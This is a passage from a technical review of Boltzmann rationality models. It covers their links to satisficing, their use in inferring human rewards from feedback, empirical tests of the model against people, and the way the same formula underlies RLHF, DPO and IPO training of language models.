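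They also point out that economists had derived the same formula from entropy before. Stahl in 1990, and Mattsson and Weibull in 2002, modeled someone who knows the rewards but needs effort to avoid mistakes in carrying out a choice, so a low β reflects those mistakes rather than ignorance of the rewards.

### Satisficing with a known average

Jeon and colleagues needed a model of people who give feedback to robots. They offer a shorter derivation that starts from Simon's satisficing and says nothing about what thinking costs. A perfectly rational person always gets the highest reward available. They model a satisficing person as one whose expected reward falls short of that by an amount ε:

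E[r] = max r − ε

Many policies meet this condition. Jeon and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, so as to assume nothing more about the person. This is Jaynes's problem with a mean of max r − ε, so the solution is a Boltzmann policy. Since mean reward rises steadily with β, every ε strictly between zero and the largest possible error corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger error means a smaller β. For options worth 0, 1 and 2, the correspondence is:

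| Person | Error ε | β |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 0 | → ∞ |
| Average reward of 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.834 |
| Random | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward of 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.834 |
| Anti-rational | 2 | → −∞ |

The largest possible error is the highest reward minus the lowest. The paper reverses the subtraction, which would make the error negative, but this doesn't affect the proof.

β can be negative because the condition is an equality. If the average only had to be *at least* 0.5, the uniform policy, with an average of 1, would meet the condition and have the highest entropy, so β would be 0.

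### A threshold is not an average

Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality "are in fact equivalent", but their condition applies to the average reward, whereas Simon's satisficer applies a threshold to each option. For example, suppose a diner will accept any dish worth at least 1, and the dishes are worth 0, 1 and 2. If an observer knows only this, the highest-entropy forecast gives the dishes probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.5, which is 0.5 below the best dish, so ε is 0.5. For that ε, the theorem gives a β of 0.834 and probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Both forecasts maximise entropy under their own constraints and have the same average error, but only the first rules out the dish worth 0. The exponential form of the second comes from constraining the average.

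The two kinds of diner also respond differently to changes in the menu. If the best dish improves from 2 to 10, the threshold diner still orders it half the time, while the Boltzmann diner orders it almost always. If the middle dish falls from 1 to 0.9, the threshold diner stops ordering it, while the Boltzmann diner's probability of ordering it falls only from 0.268 to 0.252.

The match between ε and β also holds for only one menu at a time. If the restaurant drops the worst dish, a diner whose average error stays at 0.5 must choose between the remaining two at random, so β falls from 0.834 to 0. If β stays at 0.834 instead, the average error falls to 0.30. So ε and β can't both be stable traits of the diner.

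Six years earlier, Braun and Ortega (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*, had compared the Boltzmann policy with thresholds and made the weaker claim that the two are compatible. They define a satisficer as someone who takes any option within ε of the best. They prove that with M options and a uniform π0, a Boltzmann chooser's mean reward is within (log M)/β of the highest reward. For three options and an ε of 0.5, a β of 2.2 is enough to bring the mean within ε of the highest reward. They add that "any decision taken" is then within ε of the best, but this is too strong, because the proof covers only the mean. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a β of 2.2, the mean reward is 1.88, but the chooser still picks an option worth 1 or less 11% of the time.

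A threshold can also be the better way to search. In the simulation with a million options, the Boltzmann chooser inspected about 19 on average for a mean reward of 0.89. Someone who takes the first option worth at least 0.897 also inspects about 19 on average, but gets a mean reward of 0.95. The Boltzmann policy has a lower KL divergence, 1.9 compared with 2.9, so it looks more efficient by that measure. If effort is measured by the number of options inspected, Simon's threshold rule gives more reward for the same effort.

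The satisficing theorem does support a more modest use of the formula. Jaynes's reasons for using a Boltzmann policy apply when a robot has to forecast a person's choices from only the rewards and the person's average error. Finding out whether real people choose this way requires experiments.

### Feedback as a choice

In reward learning the robot doesn't know the rewards, and tries to infer them from what people do. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of human behaviour as choices that carry this information. To interpret an action, the robot needs to know what else the person could have done, which they call the choice set. It also needs a grounding function ψ, which translates each of those options into robot behaviour, because the reward is a function of what the robot does. The probability that the person picks option c is then

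P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over the choice set. If an option could lead to several behaviours, the exponent uses their average reward.

| Feedback | Choice set | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have demonstrated | The behaviour itself |
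| Switching off | Press the button, or do nothing | Staying put from then on, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction the robot might receive | A random behaviour that fits the instruction |
| Reward or punishment | Reward, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

The Bradley–Terry model describes both an explicit comparison between two options and the implicit one a person makes when they switch a robot off. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug. Crossing is worth 1 if the person doesn't mind and −3 if they do, stopping is worth 0, and the robot assigns equal probability to the two cases. At β = 1, a person who minded would switch the robot off 95% of the time, and one who didn't would do so 27% of the time. If the person switches it off, then by Bayes's rule the robot should assign a 78% probability to the person minding. That probability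 would be only 59% at β = 0.2, and more than 99% at β = 5. In reward learning, β therefore determines how much a single action changes the robot's estimate of the reward. As β → ∞, each choice becomes a strict constraint on the reward, so a single mistake by the person can rule out the true reward.

The choice set matters just as much. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The robot can infer this if it considers the other instructions the person could have given. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot must often guess the choice set and may guess wrong. The robot in the example would have drawn the same conclusion about the rug even if the person had switched it off because dinner was ready.

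If the person's actions are independent given the reward, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. Each kind of feedback can have its own β, since someone may be reliable at comparing two behaviours and poor at demonstrating one. Because every kind of feedback depends on the same rewards, the robot can estimate the ratio of one β to another from the data, though it still can't determine the overall scale of reward.

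The robot can also use the model to choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful once the robot had a rough estimate of the reward. These simulations treated every choice as a strict constraint, so they show how informative each kind of feedback is when people make no mistakes.

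When a person can give several kinds of feedback, their choice among them is also informative. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it onto a better path probably thought a nudge wouldn't be enough. Jeon and colleagues model this as a further Boltzmann choice, with its own β that measures how well people pick the right kind of feedback.

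## Testing Boltzmann rationality as a model of people, 2018 to 2026

With the satisficing theorem, a robot can predict the choices of someone whose rewards and average error it already knows. In reward learning, the robot must instead infer the rewards from the choices, and it usually assumes that people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. If the mistakes follow some other pattern, the inferred rewards can be wrong. Since 2018, researchers have tested how well the assumption fits people and how much harm it does when it fits poorly.

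### Separating wants from mistakes

A diner who orders pizza on every visit may like pizza best and choose well, may not care what they eat and order out of habit, or may like pizza least and always choose badly. Observing more pizza orders can't show which explanation is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns reward functions into policies and so contains all the person's skill and biases. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even for an observer who can predict the person perfectly. Whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, some reward function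 makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. Unlike the trade-off between β and the reward scale, this ambiguity affects which option is best.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the realistic one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. Any such program must contain enough to reproduce the person's behaviour, and a program for "orders pizza whatever the reward" contains almost nothing else. A realistic account, with tastes, forgetfulness and a tendency to choose whatever is at the top of the menu, takes a longer program. Every realistic account also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person has the reverse tastes and always acts against them. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends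 on the programming language and someone could design a language that makes the realistic account short.

In the Boltzmann model, choices alone don't determine both the rewards and β. A β of 2 with rewards of 1 and 0 predicts the same choices as a β of −2 with rewards of −1 and 0. Requiring β to be positive rules out the second explanation, but no observation of choices could justify that requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption. Asking people what they like doesn't avoid the need for one, because their answers are also behaviour, and using them means assuming that people usually report their tastes truthfully. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree on who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a place to start.

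### People with a known goal

Researchers can test a model of mistakes directly if they know what people are trying to do. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, did this with Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They took recorded games between pairs of people in three kitchen layouts and had several models predict a player's next action from the game so far. Neither the Boltzmann model, which was given the game's goal, nor a model of an optimal player was more accurate than random guessing in any layout.

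They blame the assumption that mistakes are independent. Suppose a commuter has taken a slow route to work four days in a row. If the rewards are known and β is fixed, the Boltzmann model gives the slow route the same probability on the fifth day as on the first. A real commuter is more likely than the model predicts to take it again, out of habit or because they have never noticed a faster route.

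Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

multiplied by a base measure that favours people who nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. Each observed action then updates the forecast of later ones. For example, take two routes, with a difference of 2 in β × reward between always taking the fast one and always taking the slow one. With the base measure from their experiments, the probability of the slow route is 20% before the first day, 71% after the commuter has taken it once and 93% after four times.

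In Overcooked, this model predicted people nearly as well as one trained on a separate set of human games, although its only human data came from the game in progress, which lasted less than three minutes. Robots trained with it as a partner also cooperated better than robots trained with a Boltzmann partner, but the test partner was a program that imitated people.

The comparison used log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the Boltzmann model's poor score means that its probabilities were badly wrong for these players, though it may still have guessed right often. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that if a model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, a robot can't rely on it to infer an unknown reward. They expect their own model to be better at inferring rewards but haven't tested this.

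### Similar options and overlooked ones

Andreea Bobu and colleagues questioned the formula in 2020 because the red bus/blue bus problem arises in almost every movement. A robot arm, for example, can pass a vase in countless ways, many of them nearly identical. Their alternative gives less weight to a path with many similar neighbours. It explained people's choices better in a user study and improved what a robot arm inferred from demonstrations.

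Similar options can distort an inferred reward. Suppose a robot models a person's choice between one path to the left of a vase and nine nearly identical paths to the right. Someone who doesn't care about the side goes left half the time, but a Boltzmann model with equal rewards for all ten paths gives the left path a probability of only one in ten. To fit the person's choices, the robot has to infer that the left path's reward is higher by (log 9)/β, or about 2.2 units at β = 1, even though the person has no such preference.

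The robot can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices or fewer peanuts.

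They simulated this mistake in four grid worlds, where a person demonstrated a path to a goal across squares containing varying amounts of lava. The simulated person always picked the best path in their own choice set, while the robot assumed a different set. They ran 24 trials for each kind of error. The table gives the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true choice set.

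| Could the person choose the best path? | Robot's assumed set | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | 0.00 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. Such losses can occur when the person's best available choice is the worst in the set the robot assumes they had. For example, someone who can only demonstrate long paths through lava picks the least bad one, and a robot that assumes shorter, safer paths were available infers that the person likes lava.

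Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large assumed set, which makes the disastrous kind of error less likely. That seems sensible, but the evidence that too large a set can help is weak, because the average loss of −0.04 over 24 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.49, is indistinguishable from zero. They also tried a more realistic bias, in which the person considers only paths that end at the goal because that is what "goal" usually means. The best path in that world avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the person did not consider it. The robot mistakenly treated it as a path the person had rejected, which led to a loss of 0.67.

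### What a wrong β does

Suppose a booking app doesn't know whether a traveller prefers the window or the aisle, and assigns a probability of 1/2 to each. The traveller prefers the window by one unit of reward and has a β of 1, so they pick it 73% of the time. By Bayes's rule, after one window booking the app's probability that they prefer the window is

exp(β/2) / (exp(β/2) + exp(−β/2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β))

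where β is the value that the app assumes. After one aisle booking it is 1 minus this. The last column gives the app's average log loss, weighting the two bookings by how often this traveller makes them.

| Assumed β | Probability of "prefers window" after a window booking | After an aisle booking | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
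| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.35 |

An app that assumes a β of 5 treats a single careless booking as near-proof of the wrong preference, and on average it does worse than an app that ignores the traveller's bookings altogether. An app that assumes a β of 0.2 discards most of the information in each booking, but its loss rises by only 0.07. Setting β too low can't raise the loss by more than 0.11, the increase from learning nothing, but setting it too high can raise the loss without limit.

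In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues prove that whenever someone picks an option worse than the best by some gap, the likelihood of the true rewards is at most exp(−β × gap), a bound that shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also argue that a low β does no harm when the person never makes mistakes, because the true rewards then maximise the likelihood for any β. Their proof of this second claim leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose someone choosing between pizza and pasta orders pizza once. At β = 1, the likelihood is 0.73 if pizza is better by one unit and 0.88 if it is better by two, so a true gap of one doesn't maximise it. The estimate still ranks pizza first but overstates the gap.

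Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the asymmetry in simulation. They generated grid-world demonstrations at four values of β, ranging from nearly random to nearly optimal behaviour. Their algorithm then learned from each set while assuming each of the four values, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 repetitions. They measured how closely the learner matched the demonstrator's probability of taking the best action. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a β below the true one. Assuming the correct value mattered more as the number of demonstrations grew, and overall, slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it. The demonstrators were Boltzmann choosers, so the result concerns a wrong β in an otherwise correct model.

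### Fitting β to people

Ghosal and colleagues compared the usual practice of setting β to 1 with estimating it separately for each kind of feedback. In a calibration phase, the robot gives the person a reward function to pursue, records their choices and fits β by maximum likelihood. It then uses this β to infer unknown rewards.

In their simulations, the robot first saw 20 calibration choices spread over four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more choices. When the simulated people were very noisy, using the fitted β led to much lower regret than assuming β = 1, and did about as well as using the true β.

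They then simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with people who cared too little about later rewards and people who focused on the most intense moment of an experience, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, a robot given the exact bias often did much better. The Boltzmann model matched the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people almost perfectly, but it fit about equally well under every reward function the researchers sampled, so the robot couldn't identify the right one.

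The user study had only seven participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by giving the controls slippery dynamics. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because β also affects which request looks most informative.

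When simulated people were equally rational at both tasks, demonstrations were more informative at a high β and comparisons were more informative at a low β. A noisy demonstrator picks from a huge set of paths, most of which reveal little about the reward, while a comparison can be limited to two paths that differ in an informative way. The common advice to start with demonstrations and refine with comparisons can therefore be wrong for people who make many mistakes, though it fits what Jeon and colleagues found for people who make none.

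### Small errors in the model

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model turn into large errors in the reward. Under the Boltzmann formula the inferred difference between two options is

r(a) − r(b) = (1/β) log(π(a)/π(b))

and a logarithm is very sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose a diner would deliberately order a terrible dish once in 10,000 visits, but misreads the menu and orders it once in 100. The slips change the dish's frequency by one percentage point. At β = 1 they raise its inferred reward by 4.6 units relative to the other dishes. The same number of slips towards a dish that the diner orders half the time would hardly matter.

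In 2023 Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that a small but carefully chosen error in the model of a person can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. They also found conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, so better models of people would reliably give more accurate rewards. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate were more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the model, such as a slightly wrong discount factor, can lead to very large errors in the reward. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about which errors can occur, but nobody has established which assumptions real human errors satisfy.

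In 2021 Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated biased people, modelling each bias as a change to the Bellman equation. A robot that treated these people as Boltzmann choosers could do worse than if it had learned nothing from them, as with the overconfident booking app. But a robot with a correct model of the bias could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

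A person's mistakes can tell a robot things about their rewards that perfect choices would not. Someone who always takes the best option behaves identically whether the options are worth 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1.9 and 2. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes the middle option 24% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second, so how often they choose it shows how close it is to the best. This advantage depends on the robot knowing how the person makes mistakes, which is the hard part.

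### Letting β vary

If people are careful in some situations and careless in others, a natural change is to let β depend on the situation. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes giving each state s its own β(s), so that

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) r(s))

where the sum runs over the states on the path. One person's behaviour can't test this model, because β(s) r(s) is just another reward function and an ordinary Boltzmann chooser with that reward would behave identically. It also isn't quite a model of carelessness. A low β(s) on an icy road describes a driver who gives little weight to the reward there when planning a route, not one who steers badly after arriving. Lerner recognises that the parameters are redundant for one person and proposes fitting several people who share a goal but differ in β(s). Apart from limited tests on simulated agents, nobody ran the planned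 experiments.

It is also easier to give each annotator a separate β when they share a goal. If one annotator is more consistent than another, the reason can't be that one cares more, as it could be when Ann and Ben chose between pizza and pasta. Other researchers vary β with an annotator's expertise or the estimated difficulty of a comparison.

Horter and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary it with the answer the annotator prefers. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that a preference reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

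β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. Because D depends on the preferred answer and not only on the question, someone who gets the Linda problem right keeps a high β.

They tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, one with 205 questions and one with about 29,000. No annotators took part. The researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They used these labels to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people prefer, and then used the reward model to train a language model. On the larger set the results were:

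| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Biased labels, β = 1 | 1.8% |
| Biased labels, β set by the judge | 67.6% |

Other constant values of β did about as badly as β = 1, and a little algebra explains why. Let Δ be the reward of the correct answer minus the reward of the biased one. Starting from Δ = 0, a small increase in Δ changes the log-likelihood of the labels in proportion to

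0.25 β₁ − 0.75 β₂

where β₁ applies to labels that favour the correct answer and β₂ to labels that favour the biased one. The log-likelihood has a single peak, so the correct answer ends up with the higher reward only if β₁ is more than three times β₂. No constant β can achieve that. With equal numbers of both labels, any β₁ above β₂ is enough, and the method then reached 82.7%, compared with 47.9% for a constant β.

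The method therefore lets the judge override the annotators, and it works only as well as the judge does. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a constant β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used correct answers from a validation set to choose k and θ, and 20 examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdict where it was systematically wrong. On the smaller set, the improvement over the untrained model was 8.3 points, which isn't statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

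Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it could be paternalistic to let a language model decide that people didn't mean what they said. They limit the method to biases that psychologists have documented for decades, and these tests had a correct answer to check against. Most preferences have no correct answer, so it would be much harder to tell whether the model was removing a bias or overruling a person's taste.

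### People who are still learning

All of these methods assume that the person already knows what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. The observer sees which films the viewer picks but not how much they enjoy them. What the observer can infer about the viewer's tastes depends on how the viewer learns.

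If the viewer is a no-regret learner, whose average regret per film goes to zero, the observer can find the best genre by always predicting that the viewer's favourite is the genre they watched last. For rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward lost by following these predictions is at most 1 plus the viewer's total regret.

But the observer can't learn the rewards of the other genres. A viewer who watches only thrillers from the start has no regret, whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy all genres equally. No method can tell these two cases apart, so in at least one of them the error in the inferred rewards never shrinks.

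If the viewer is instead a Boltzmann chooser with a fixed, known β, whose guesses converge on the true rewards, the observer can recover all the rewards up to a constant. It treats the frequencies with which the viewer has picked each genre as a Boltzmann policy. At β = 1, a viewer who picks thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30% values thrillers log 2, or about 0.69, more than comedies. Early picks based on poor guesses distort the frequencies, but their influence fades. If the viewer's total error grows like √T over T films, the observer's total error grows at most like √(T log T). The bound gets worse when the viewer rarely picks some genre, for the same reason that rare slips distorted the terrible dish's reward.

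Abdel Sadek and colleagues list as an open problem whether the observer can also identify a Boltzmann viewer's best option and match the viewer's choice probabilities. Their own theorem partly answers this for a single repeated choice. If every inferred reward is within ε of the truth, the option that looks best has a true reward within 2ε of the highest, and the KL divergence between the two Boltzmann policies is at most 2βε. So both errors also shrink on average. Only the stronger bounds they conjecture, which don't get worse when some option is rare, remain open.

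A viewer who keeps picking some bad films therefore reveals more about their tastes than one who learns to avoid them. Real viewers probably fit neither description exactly. In the Horizon Task, people chose more randomly when they had more choices left, so their β seems to change as they learn. An observer who assumes a constant β would conclude from the early, more random choices that the viewer hardly cares which film they see.

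## Learning rewards from comparisons and training language models on them, 2017 to 2026

Chatbot developers use comparisons to learn much of what people want. An annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward to these comparisons and then trains the model to score highly on it. The Boltzmann formula appears in both steps, first to predict which reply an annotator will pick and then to give the policy that maximises the training objective. Each use has its own parameter, and papers write β for either one.

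### Teaching a robot by comparing clips

Recognising a good backflip is easier than writing down a reward for one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. A neural network assigns a reward to each step of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry model, with β set to 1, predicts the person's answer from the two clips' total rewards.

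The reward network is fitted to people's answers by maximum likelihood, while the agent trains on the fitted reward and supplies new clips to compare. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a preference for each clip, and the researchers discarded pairs that people couldn't compare. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the agent a backflip.

The researchers made one change to the formula. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability becomes

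0.05 + 0.9 × σ(difference in total reward)

where σ is the logistic function. Under the plain formula, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in reward grows, but real people occasionally give the wrong answer even when the right one is obvious. Without the allowance, one careless answer against a gap of 10 has a log loss of 10, and the network would shrink the gap to reduce it. With the allowance, no single answer can have a loss of more than log 20, or 3.0.

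### From clips to replies

For a chatbot, the reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. If the annotator preferred reply y₁ to reply y₂, the loss for that comparison is

−log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Bradley used the same likelihood for the taste test, which had 372 comparisons of four products, but chatbot data have far fewer comparisons per item. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a chatbot's replies usually appear in one comparison each, so N replies give only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N unrelated scores would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

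The method can work anyway because the network computes each score from the text, so a comparison also affects the scores of similar replies. Sun and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards approach the true ones, up to a constant, as the amount of data grows. Their proof assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that few comparisons pair replies of very different quality.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

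In the next step, the developer trains the language model to maximise

E[r] − λ KL(π‖π0)

where π0 is normally the model as it was before this step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kinds of reply on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the replies. This is the objective from the theory of bounded rationality with 1/β written as λ, so for each prompt the best policy is

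π(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

The designer can't calculate this policy directly, because Z is a sum over every reply the model could write. RLHF therefore approximates it with reinforcement learning, typically PPO, which requires generating and scoring new replies throughout training.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the policy on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts by taking the logarithm of the best policy:

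log π(y) = log π0(y) + r(y)/λ − log Z

Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π0(y)) + λ log Z

The troublesome Z is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both replies in a comparison. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, and in the difference it cancels:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = λ log(π(y₁)/π0(y₁)) − λ log(π(y₂)/π0(y₂))

Putting this difference into the logistic function gives

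P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(λ log(π(y₁)/π0(y₁)) − λ log(π(y₂)/π0(y₂)))

The policy is now the only unknown. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of this probability, and an ordinary training program can minimise it on a fixed set of comparisons. The policy still implies a reward, λ log(π/π0). Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form after adding a constant for each prompt. Adding these constants changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

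As an example, suppose there are only two possible replies, to which π0 gives probabilities of 0.2 (A) and 0.8 (B). Annotators prefer A 73% of the time, so the gap in reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. With λ = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/0.5), or 7.39. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, and the probability of A rises to 0.65. The DPO formula recovers the gap from these probabilities:

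0.5 × (log(0.649/0.2) − log(0.351/0.8)) = 0.5 × (1.18 + 0.82) = 1

Other values of λ give different policies from the same comparisons:

| λ | 1/λ | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | → 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9998 |

When there are replies other than A and B, the loss doesn't determine their probabilities. If A's probability halves and B's falls to about a fifteenth of what it was, the implied gap is still 1. For this reason, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that ranking a pair correctly doesn't guarantee better replies. The probability that A and B lose can go to replies that no annotator has seen.

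### Two parameters and one reward scale

Rafailov and colleagues write λ as β, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) still does. In this notation, a large β keeps the policy close to π0, whereas a large rationality parameter concentrates it on the best reply. Sun and colleagues instead use β for the annotators' reliability, which is the rationality parameter in its usual sense.

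Both parameters affect the trained policy. If annotators choose according to σ(β × difference in r) and the developer fits a reward model with β set to 1, the fitted reward is βr. Training on it gives

π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp((β/λ) r(y))

so the policy's own rationality parameter, measured on the annotators' reward scale, is β/λ. Suppose the annotators in the example had been more careful, with β = 2 instead of 1. They would have preferred A 88% of the time, the fitted gap would have been 2, and the same λ of 0.5 would have given A a probability of 0.93. Doubling λ to 1 brings it back to 0.65. A change in the units of reward makes no difference, because β changes to match.

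However, β describes the annotators and determines how much each comparison reveals, while the developer chooses λ. If λ stays fixed, less reliable annotators produce smaller gaps between the fitted rewards and a policy closer to π0, which is sensible caution even if unintended. Christiano and colleagues removed this effect by rescaling the fitted rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the agent.

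### Unanimous preferences

If annotators always prefer A to B, no finite gap in reward is large enough to fit their choices exactly, just as Bradley's estimates had no finite maximum when one item was unbeaten. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty then has no effect on the trained policy. With an infinite gap, exp(r/λ) outweighs π0 for every λ (their τ), so the best policy never produces B.

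People may rarely all prefer the same option, but small samples of annotators often agree unanimously. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three annotators will all pick A about half the time. When each pair has only one label, every pair is unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explain why RLHF with a separate reward model is less prone to this problem. Developers regularise reward models, which keeps the fitted gaps from growing too large. For instance, if regularisation held the gap at 3, a λ of 3 would still keep A's probability at 0.40. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although stopping training early helps.

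Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the probability that a reply beats a randomly drawn one. With two replies and a share p of annotators preferring A, IPO multiplies A's odds under π0 by exp((p − 0.5)/λ). If all annotators prefer A and λ = 0.5, A gets a probability of 0.40 instead of 1. IPO drops the Bradley–Terry model of the annotators, but the result is still a Boltzmann policy relative to π0.

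Near-unanimous preferences also make the model's other predictions sensitive to small changes in those preferences. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers a case in which A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that A beats C 67% of the time. If A beat B 98% of the time instead, the prediction would fall to 50%.

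### Annotators who want different things

A company might train a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, 80% of them from high-income families. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use this example in *Distributional Preference Learning* to show what happens when the data omit something that affects people's answers, in this case family income. The high-income students would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, while the other 20% want to hear about them. If every student picks the reply they prefer, the fitted reward is lower by log 4, or 1.39, for a reply that mentions the grants than for one that doesn't.

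Suppose a mention costs each high-income student 1 unit of reward and gives each low-income student 10. The average effect is +1.2, and the fitted reward has the wrong sign. If the benefit were 2, the average would be −0.4 and the fitted reward would have the right sign. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can get both right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this impossibility in general.

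They also show that if annotators compare all pairs of replies equally often, the fitted rewards rank the replies by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a reply wins. This follows from the equation for Bradley's taste test, which sets each item's expected wins equal to its actual wins. IPO maximises the same kind of win rate, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

A Borda count depends on which other replies are in the data. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, so its average win rate is higher. The fitted model puts B first and predicts that it beats A 58% of the time, although the true figure is 40%. If C were not in the data, the model would put A first.

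*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind in simulated RLHF. With two options, the trained policy almost always chose the majority's favourite, but when a third was added, it almost always chose the other of the original two. The paper instead proposes the maximal lottery, a random mixture of options that no other mixture beats by majority vote, which chose the favourite in both cases.

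A larger reward model wouldn't have prevented the reversal. Wills and colleagues prove that preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly only if their log-odds add up to zero around every triple of replies (A against B, B against C, C against A). In the example, A beats B and C by the same margin, so the model would need B and C to be equally popular, yet everyone prefers B to C. The majority ranks A first, B second and C third, so the failure doesn't require cyclic preferences.

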